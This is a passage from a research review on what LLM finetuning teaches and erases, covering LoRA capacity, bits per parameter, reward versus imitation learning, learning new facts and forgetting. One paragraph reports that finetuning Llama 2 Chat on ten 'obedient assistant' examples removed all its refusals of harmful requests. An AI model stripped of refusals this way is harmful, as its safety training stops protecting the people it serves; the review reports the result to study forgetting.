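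Zeng and colleagues subtracted their trace from a model's activations at inference time, without changing its weights. They used a publicly released biomedical version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 34.7% on MMStar, a test of general image understanding. The original model scored 55.0%. Subtracting 60% of the trace at eight layers raised the biomedical model's score to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss. Subtracting the full trace lowered the score to 24.8%, and subtracting 120% lowered it to 3.0%. Traces from other domains made the model worse. The method recovered a similar share of the loss in a second family of models but only 2% in a third.

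Subtracting a small adapter could overshoot in the same way. The adapter's bias may differ in strength from the bias in the fully finetuned model, particularly if the two were trained at different learning rates. The adapter will also have learned some facts, which the subtraction would remove.

Zeng and colleagues had more success preventing the trace from forming. They added a penalty that keeps the average activation at one layer close to the original model's. In one comparison, this halved the trace and left the loss on biomedical data almost unchanged, at 1.480 with the penalty and 1.470 without it. The penalty's benefit for general ability is less clear, because the model finetuned without it in the same comparison had lost no accuracy on MMStar, scoring 55.5% like the original model.

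## How much data and how many parameters facts and style require

Zhang and Wu's small adapters learned topic and style but fewer facts, which could simply reflect the number of facts in a corpus. Other experiments test this more directly because the researchers know or can estimate how much there is to learn.

### Intrinsic dimension

An early method restricts finetuning far more than ordinary LoRA does. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the weights of a finetuned model as

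θ = θ₀ + P(v),

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, v is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those numbers over all the weights. They trained only v and searched for the smallest d that reached 90% of the accuracy of full finetuning. They call this d the task's intrinsic dimension. The table gives it for two tasks, using a version that also learns one scale per layer. MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same and has about 363,000.

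| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

QQP has almost 100 times as many examples as MRPC, but RoBERTa-Base needed no more parameters for it, and RoBERTa-Large needed fewer than four times as many. Most of the extra examples illustrate the same rule, so they add little for the model to store. In a list of unrelated facts, by contrast, each one adds something new.

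The 90% threshold is lenient. If full finetuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On a balanced two-way task, where guessing gets 50%, that target is only about three quarters of full finetuning's improvement over guessing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension d of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining did not include the tasks. They interpret d as the description length of a task for someone who already has the pretrained model. A small d may therefore mean that the task is simple in itself or that the model learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. The fall in d is evidence for the second explanation.

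### Where low-rank adapters fall behind

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* tested LoRA on harder material. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of plain text from the field or about 100 million tokens of questions with answers. They measured learning with HumanEval (short programming problems) or GSM8K (school maths word problems), and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives scores in per cent for full finetuning and for LoRA at rank 256, which is high by usual standards.

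| Training data | New skill: full | New skill: LoRA | Old abilities: full | Old abilities: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, plain text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-skill scores are each method's best, and the scores on old abilities sometimes come from a different checkpoint. When trained on plain text, LoRA fell further behind full finetuning as the amount of data grew. When trained on questions and answers, it caught up, but for code it needed rank 256, and rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes over the data. LoRA preserved much more of the model's old abilities than full finetuning did after training on code, but hardly more after training on maths, where full finetuning better balanced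 learning new skills with keeping old ones.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA forgot less than full finetuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage does not come only from learning less. The exception was at high learning rates, where LoRA could forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still caused a substantial drop in performance on the original domain.

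In the code experiment, full finetuning changed the weights along 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter allows. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the task needs so many, because full finetuning may produce a high-rank change even when a low-rank one would work.

Newer experiments attribute the limit to the size of the dataset. For *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines finetuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate at each. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA and full finetuning lowered the loss at the same pace. A low-rank adapter kept up at first, but after a number of steps that depended on its rank, it learned less efficiently, as if it were running out of capacity.

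The placement of the adapters also mattered. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion for attention and 0.24 billion for the MLP layers). Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, compared LoRA ranks on reasoning and recall datasets and found LoRA competitive with full finetuning, particularly on reasoning.

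### Bits per parameter

Estimating when an adapter is full requires knowing how much information each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on synthetic facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), whose information content they could calculate exactly. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, and rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not lower this limit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As they enlarged the dataset, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

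The lower figure gives a rough estimate of how much an adapter like Zhang and Wu's can store. Rank 8 left 0.3% of 7 billion parameters trainable, which is 21 million parameters, or 42 million bits at 2 bits each. If each biomedical abstract contains ten new facts, and each fact has one of about 1,000 equally likely values, then each fact takes 10 bits and each abstract adds 100.

| Trainable part | Parameters | Bits at 2 per parameter | Abstracts whose facts would fit |
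|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (0.04%) | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | 56,000 |
| Rank 8 (0.3%) | 21 million | 42 million | 420,000 |
| Whole model | 7 billion | 14 billion | 140 million |

A rank-1 adapter has more than enough capacity for the facts in a few thousand abstracts, but even the rank-8 adapter is too small for those in a million. This fits Zhang and Wu's finding that LoRA fell behind on facts mainly when there were many documents. Memorising the abstracts word for word would take far more capacity. At Llama 2's original perplexity of 5.66, or 2.5 bits per token, a million abstracts of 300 tokens come to 750 million bits, about 18 times what the rank-8 adapter can hold.

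The budget assumes that an adapter stores information as efficiently as a whole model trained from scratch, which nobody has established. *Memorization for Good* (2023) offers some support. GPT-2 memorised random orderings of bytes with only 1,000 trainable numbers, spread over its weights much as in Aghajanyan and colleagues' method. But memorising took longer with fewer trainable numbers. Messages of 3,000 tokens took 1,673 passes with 10,000 trainable numbers and 184 with 100,000. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, however, found that raising LoRA's rank adds far fewer effective directions than the higher rank allows, so large adapters may leave much of their capacity unused.

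The per-parameter figures also describe how much a model can store after very long training. A model may not learn a finding that appears once in its corpus, even if it has plenty of capacity left.

The number of parameters needed to memorise a message also depends on pretraining. In the GPT-2 experiment, news was easiest to memorise, followed by biomedical abstracts and then random words. With 1,000 trainable parameters, a GPT-2 with random weights could not memorise messages efficiently.

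### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning seems to need much less capacity than imitation. Thinking Machines found that LoRA at rank 1 matched full finetuning in experiments on maths problems. They had expected this because a reward contains so little information.

A model that learns to imitate a text gets roughly one bit of information from each token, so a worked solution of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 bits. When a model is instead rewarded for correct answers, it writes the solution itself and learns only whether it was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

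The two signals also differ in how much of their information is useful. A worked solution contains both the method and incidental wording, and imitation trains the model to reproduce both because nothing in the text distinguishes them. When the model is rewarded for correct answers instead, incidental wording is as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so its effects cancel out over many attempts.

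Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few trainable parameters finetuning needs. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest directions of each weight matrix and recombines them using fixed random matrices. It trains only the weights on those random matrices, and many layers can share these weights. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

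| Trainable parameters | Trained with rewards | Trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. The rewards in this experiment could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), so the model improved while storing at most about 0.2% of that.

The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned, because the untrained model's score evidently depends a good deal on the prompt. In a second set-up, with different training problems and a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Harder tests give clearer evidence of learning. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full finetuning.

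Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. The difference between model families fits this conjecture. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

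The reward argument also implies that this efficiency would not extend to learning new facts. The reward for an attempt provides one bit of information on average if the model is right half the time, 0.08 bits if it is right 99% of the time, and none if it always fails. If a fact has 1,000 possible answers and the model has no reason to prefer any of them, it would need about 1,000 guesses on average to get its first reward, whereas a text that states the answer supplies it at once.

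Imitation can also require few parameters if all the examples demonstrate the same behaviour. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, finetuned three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full finetuning made the models safer but worse at maths, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability. In the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning.

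Full finetuning spread its changes across many directions, with a stable rank between 40 and 100 in most layers of that model. Stable rank is the total squared strength of a change divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. Earlier work suggests that refusal depends on one or a few directions, so most of that change may have been unnecessary.

To explain when this works, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a linear model and found that the damage to an old ability grows with

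(adapter rank − rank the new task needs) / dimension of the old ability.

Excess rank therefore does little harm to an ability that is spread over many dimensions. Their theory predicts that LoRA protects an old ability less well when that ability has few dimensions. They found this when they started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, where the ability to preserve was following instructions.

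### Finetuning on new facts

Language models are slow to learn new facts through finetuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues finetuned a model to answer factual questions without looking anything up, and varied the share of questions whose answers were new to it. The model learned these questions significantly more slowly than those whose answers it already knew. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose linearly.

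This is useful evidence on whether facts are slow to learn because they are complex. Both groups consisted of short factual questions and answers, so they were much more alike than a fact and a style are, but they differed in familiarity. Some of the gap might still reflect other differences, since unknown facts often concern obscure subjects with unusual names.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found a related effect among facts that a model has already seen. They finetuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a set of questions, all with true answers. The models finetuned on the better-known half did better on the test questions, by 7% on MMLU, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions, and did as well as models finetuned on the full set.

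In their explanation, a model asked for a person's occupation can use a complex feature, the name, to recall the answer, or a simple one, the type of question, to guess a common occupation such as "actor". If the model has stored the fact only weakly, the name helps little, and finetuning shifts attention from the name to the type of question. The model then starts guessing on questions it could have answered. Ghosal and colleagues proved this for a one-layer transformer, where a smaller shift in attention is enough to suppress a less firmly stored fact. In simulations, the harm shrank as pretraining went on and even rare facts became well stored.

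*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possible cause of false answers. After a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles the shift in topic prior that Zhang and Wu measured, so training on facts can also teach a model something general and easy to learn.

### Varying style and facts separately

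Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, argue that there is no sharp divide between customising a model's behaviour and giving it new knowledge. They first reproduced the usual finding that finetuning teaches style more easily than facts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024). To teach style, they finetuned it on chatbot replies in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, one tone at a time. Another model then matched the finetuned models' replies to the tones with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for random matching. To teach facts, they finetuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its training data ended. It correctly answered only 11% of questions about the articles.

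Besides the difference between style and facts, these two tasks differ in how much the model has to learn and how closely the training data resembles the test. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits, whereas the articles contain hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone data consisted of conversations like those in the test, but the model had to learn the facts from articles and then answer questions.

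They therefore varied these factors separately, training nearly 700 models on invented or little-known facts.

- **Quantity.** Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 200 to 4,000, although the amount of training data rose in proportion.
- **Kind of information.** Numbers were harder to learn than categories, such as which fossils occur together. Facts about a character's feelings were usually at least as easy as categories.
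- **Format.** Questions and answers were generally the best training data and Wikipedia-style articles among the worst. Training on questions and answers even worked better than training on articles when the test was to fill a gap in an article.
- **Use.** Models that could state a fact when asked often failed to use it as a step in reasoning.
- **Subject.** Facts about the outside world were not noticeably harder than facts about a character the model was supposed to play.

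The last result most directly challenges the idea that facts are complex features, because playing a character is close to what people usually mean by style. But the training text included about 10,000 characters on each fact, whereas a finding in a specialist corpus may appear in a single sentence. The experiment shows that a model can learn a small number of facts well when they are repeated in many wordings. It could still learn few facts from ordinary abstracts.

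Limited capacity also doesn't easily explain the effect of quantity. At 10 bits each, 4,000 facts take 40,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Zhao and colleagues don't identify the cause. Similar facts may interfere with one another, or the model may need even more repetition when it has more to learn. Calculating capacity can therefore show that an adapter is too small, but an adapter with enough capacity won't necessarily learn all the facts.

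### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that finetuning mostly teaches style. It comes from the 2023 LIMA paper, in which Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 examples. They concluded that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

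Critics objected that the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts too little benefit from more data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert both found that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Chen and colleagues found that finetuning only the output layer was not enough for maths, and concluded that learning to reason is more than superficial.

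Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. They replace both with a length:

C(T, δ | θ) is the number of bits in the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ.

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program if the program can use one. The program can contain a prompt, an adapter, or compressed training examples that it uses to finetune the model before answering. The shortest successful programs used prompts, medium-length ones used training examples, and the longest used adapters.

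A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Before adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

Parameter counts can overstate how much a model learns in finetuning. The study's GSM8K training data compresses to about 30 million bits. Finetuning on it can therefore add at most that much information, plus the length of the short program that does the training, even if it changes all 3 billion parameters of a small model.

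The definition doesn't fix how short a program must be or how high it must score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose. Leaving both open answers the critics, since a task can require only a short program for a moderate score and a long one for a high score. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. All the measured lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist, and no one can yet measure how long a program would need to be without the pretrained model.

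A few thousand bits were enough to bring out French vocabulary and arithmetic, even though neither is a matter of style in the ordinary sense. So few bits were needed because the model had already learned both.

### How far "style is cheap, facts are expensive" holds

For new facts taken together, part of the claim follows from counting. If each of N independent facts has 1,000 equally likely values, no model or training method can store them all exactly in fewer than about 10N bits, so a million such facts need about 10 million bits. Choosing one of ten tones the model already knows takes about 3.3 bits, even if the model then uses that tone in a million documents.

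The contrast between facts and style mostly disappears when facts are considered one at a time. One fact with 1,000 possible values carries as much information as three such choices of tone, and Zhao and colleagues found in a controlled comparison that facts about the world were about as easy to learn as facts about a character. The remaining difference is that there are many facts, and each usually has few examples of its own.

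Like Zhang and Wu's, these experiments used only familiar styles, and an unfamiliar one could require a model to store much more information. To write correctly in an invented dialect with 100,000 irregular word forms, each an arbitrary choice among 1,000 possibilities, a model would have to store about a million bits, the same as for 100,000 new facts. Finetuning small adapters on such a dialect and on an equally long list of facts, with the same number of examples for each item, would show whether style is inherently easier to learn than facts.

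## What is lost when a finetuned model forgets

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant. The model had refused every harmful request in a test set before this finetuning, and it refused none afterwards. Further finetuning on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This suggests that most of the model's safety training had survived, although ten examples might be enough to teach a behaviour as uniform as refusing even if it had not.

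Researchers explain forgetting in at least four ways. More than one can be true of the same model, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What finetuning changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in priors | Which topic, style or task the model expects | A different prompt or some retraining restores the ability |
| Overwriting | The stored facts and skills | The model has to learn them again |
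| Distortion | The representations that older abilities depend on | Forgetting grows with the change in representations |
| Lack of capacity | Old information makes way for new | Small models with long pretraining forget most, even if old data stays in the mix |

If topic and style are simple features that finetuning changes quickly, and facts are complex features that it changes slowly, then early forgetting should mostly be a shift in the model's priors, and its knowledge should survive. Zhang and Wu found that topic and style accounted for most of the increase in loss on web text, which fits this account. But a model's loss can rise while its abilities stay intact, so it matters whether an experiment measured loss or abilities.

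### Abilities that come back

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for and applies the matching ability, and that finetuning biases this inference towards the new task. For example, if a model considers an old and a new task equally likely before it reads the prompt, and the prompt's wording favours the old task by 4 to 1, the model gives the old task a probability of 80%. If finetuning makes the new task 20 times as likely as the old one before the model reads the prompt, that probability drops to 4/24, or 17%. A prompt that favours the old task by 100 to 1 would raise it to 83%.

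They therefore changed prompts to look less like the finetuning data while still requiring the same ability. For example, instruction tuning had made models worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt, and translating the prompt into another language recovered some of this ability. The simple-feature account predicts this result, since the new task is common to all the finetuning examples and the model could learn to expect it very quickly. But the task's frequency would explain the result equally well.

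In a stricter test, Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and universities, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then finetuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To check whether the model still had the facts, they took checkpoints from throughout this training, finetuned each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would score close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end. Almost all the apparent forgetting was therefore reversible, although retraining on half the old questions is much more work than changing a prompt.

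The result fits the simple-feature account, because something general changed first and the facts survived, but it doesn't confirm the account. Both sets of questions covered the same six attributes, so neither the topic nor the style had changed much. Zheng and colleagues say the model lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knows to the task, but they don't identify a feature of the text that this depends on.

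The lowest layers seemed to matter most for forgetting. Freezing them raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new people stayed above 99%. Keeping a fifth of the old questions in the training data instead raised accuracy on the original people to 77%. Freezing can also make it harder for the model to learn new facts. In a test that updated facts in successive batches, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

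They also tried subtracting the weight changes from early in the second round of finetuning, which is similar to Zhang and Wu's proposal to subtract a small adapter. This restored accuracy on the original people to only 23%, with accuracy on the new people still above 99%. So even when the model still stores the facts, subtracting the early changes may not be enough to make them usable.

### Features that do not come back

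*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) describes a different kind of damage. When a pretrained network gets a new output layer with random weights, its first errors are large, and they change the lower layers before the output layer becomes accurate. The features change for the kinds of input in the finetuning data but not for other kinds, so the two sets of features no longer match. On ten image datasets, full finetuning was on average 2% more accurate than a linear probe on familiar kinds of images but 7% less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues measured ability, not loss. Their explanation applies to both simple and complex features, so the result is not evidence for or against a role for simplicity.

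Simplicity has a much more direct role in an experiment that Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski report in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features* (2023). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 until the classifiers got every training image right. Then they added a small square to the corner of each image, whose colour indicated the class, and continued training. The classifiers' accuracy on images without squares fell to chance, even though everything they had been using was still in the training images.

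The network's representations of ordinary pictures varied along far fewer directions than before, at every layer. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the squares and trained it on the original images again, it learned more slowly than a network starting from random weights and did not catch up in the same training time. The network had done more than stop using its old features. It seems to have overwritten them, or distorted them so severely that they no longer helped.

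It is surprising that the network changed at all, because it already classified every training image correctly and had little error left to correct. It may have changed because Masarczyk and colleagues reused their original training settings, which may have included a high initial learning rate. But the network forgot more when a larger share of the images had squares, so restarting the training can't be the whole explanation.

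Simplicity bias explains this result better than it explains any other in this section. The result concerns which features the model relies on, and it is measured by what the model can do. It is an extreme case because the square predicted every label. In domain finetuning, no simple feature can predict every next token, so a language model's other features always remain somewhat useful for its predictions.

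### Large steps and long pretraining

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, finetuned four models of about a billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, on a set of conversations at a range of learning rates. They compared models with the same finetuning loss, which ruled out longer training on the conversations as the reason some forgot more. Models finetuned at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

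Their representations had also rotated further from those of the original model. Rofin and colleagues found that larger steps rotate the representations in proportion to their size, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a small step rotates the representations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 0.10, while a step twice as large rotates them by 2 units but lowers the loss by only 0.15. Lowering the loss by 0.30 would then take three small steps, which rotate the representations by 3 units in total, or two large steps, which rotate them by 4.

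These results support the distortion explanation. They conflict with the view that the finetuning data alone determines what a model forgets, since the data and the final loss were the same. Simplicity may still be involved. In a diagonal linear network, Rofin and colleagues found that large steps removed features that pretraining had used but the new task did not need, while small steps fitted the new task and kept more of those features. The solutions found with large steps therefore had fewer features and were simpler in that sense. The experiments on language models did not test whether the lost features were complex.

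Forgetting also depends on how long pretraining lasted. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before instruction tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several reasoning and knowledge tests. This effect, which the paper calls catastrophic overtraining, did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

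Springer and colleagues explain it with the two-layer linear network, which learns its strongest features first. Suppose a weak feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and strength 3 in the finetuning task. If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, both of the feature's weights are zero and finetuning doesn't change them, so the squared error on the pretraining task is 1² = 1. If pretraining continues until the network learns the feature, finetuning moves it from 1 to 3. The error on the pretraining task is then (3 − 1)² = 4, so the extra pretraining has made the finetuned network worse at that task.

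Random noise in the weights has a similar effect. Each feature the network has learned adds to what the noise can disturb, and learning a feature below a certain strength does more harm than good. The weakest features, which the network learns last, are the first to fall below this threshold. In this model, the order of learning directly explains the forgetting. But "simple" here only means strong in the data, and a real network can learn new features during finetuning.

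Springer and colleagues measured ability in the OLMo models, but measured perplexity on web text in small models they pretrained themselves. The small models became steadily more sensitive to noise and finetuning as pretraining went on.

Rofin and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to developers lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Lower rates let a model settle where its loss surface is sharper, so small changes to the weights have larger effects. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stays constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply. Forgetting after finetuning rose at the same time. This evidence is correlational. The falling rate also can't be the only cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for all their small models, and sensitivity still increased with more pretraining.

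### Running out of room

Longer pretraining also uses up more of a model's capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the others by penalizing forgetting during finetuning. Before finetuning, the model generated text to stand in for the pretraining data, which is often unavailable. Finetuning then included a penalty on KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's token probabilities on that text had moved from the original ones.

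With this penalty, a 205-million-parameter model learned from mathematical text with very little forgetting of general web text. LoRA without the penalty learned less and forgot more than full finetuning, though it usually forgets less. Marek and colleagues also finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language. To generate replay text, they prompted the model with only the marker that begins a text, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the opening of a clinical trial report. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in the model's accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

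Most of the forgetting was therefore avoidable, even at high learning rates. A model's predictions on old text drift partly because an ordinary finetuning loss doesn't penalize the change.

Replay was no longer enough to prevent forgetting when the model had little capacity left. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let this model store about 22 million bits. When Marek and colleagues finetuned it on Spanish, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

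The simple-feature account does not explain this difference, since changing a topic prior takes very few bits. But the result does not contradict the account either, because learning Spanish requires a model to store a lot of new information. A better test would use replay while finetuning a nearly full model on a style it already knows. If adopting a familiar style takes little capacity, the model should forget much less than it does when it learns Spanish. Apart from the Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues used models with at most 46 million parameters, mostly measured loss, and inferred capacity from model size and length of pretraining.

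### Predicting how much a model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and software tool use, with either imitation or reinforcement learning. Even when both methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by imitation lost more accuracy on six tests of other abilities.

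The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models on the new task,

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)],

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the original and finetuned models give to an answer y. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks. In a small image classifier, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. For the classifier, measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

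The classifier's task shows why the two methods differ. It had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, it initially gives "4" a probability of 50%, "0" 20% and the odd digits 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so it tends to keep their proportions and only remove the odd digits. Imitation might use "0" as the label for every even picture, and the classifier then has to abandon its preferred answer. The reinforcement learning solution is only ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats from the original, compared with ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the imitation solution. (These figures use KL divergence in the opposite direction, as the paper's theorem does. That version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

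But imitation doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

They say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. The relationship may be weaker than their experiments suggest. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and lost ability was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and larger shifts did not always come with more forgetting. The simple-feature account fits both papers' results but doesn't explain them, because KL divergence measures how much a model's answers change, not whether the change is simple. A change in style that needs few parameters could change the answers more than many new facts would.

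Small changes inside a network can also cause a good deal of forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each weight matrix, which is the strongest new direction that LoRA had added. In a Llama 2 7B model finetuned on maths, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. In a second model, RoBERTa, weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. This suggests that the intruder dimensions caused some of the forgetting.

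The researchers measured forgetting in this intervention by the loss on text like the pretraining data. Nobody has shown that intruder dimensions encode an exaggerated style or topic prior, although a strong change that uses few parameters and contributes little to the new task would be a natural place to find one. This evidence is therefore only consistent with the account. Intruder dimensions also accumulate. When the researchers finetuned RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, the model forgot earlier tasks faster with LoRA than with full finetuning.

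Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, examined which texts a model forgets. They finetuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. They could explain more than half of the variation in these increases by assigning one number to each task and one to each document, then multiplying the two. This approximation would be exact if every task harmed the same documents in the same proportions. Adding two more such products raised the figure to at least 69%.

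The small number of patterns suggests that different finetuning tasks cause similar, general changes, as the simple-feature account would predict. Other details count against a version of this account in which forgetting comes mainly from a shift towards the finetuning topic. In that case, the similarity between a task and a document should help predict forgetting, but several measures of text similarity all had correlations below 0.25 with it. Some of the patterns also have no obvious meaning. For instance, OLMo-7B forgot programming questions from Stack Overflow less when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. Newer models such as OLMo 2 needed more patterns than older ones such as Pythia to reach the same accuracy.

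### Counting what a model loses and gains

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question before and after further training. It tests almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks.

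They also corrected for guessing. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right both before and after training, but 12% of its answers change from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, the 30% it got wrong are three quarters of its guesses, so about 10% of all its answers were lucky. If its guesses after training are independent of those before, about 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of answers would change from right to wrong by luck. Corrected forgetting is therefore 12% − 3% = 9%, although the average score hasn't changed. The correction may be too small because the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so a model that is unsure of an answer might get it right in one run and wrong in the next without any training in between.

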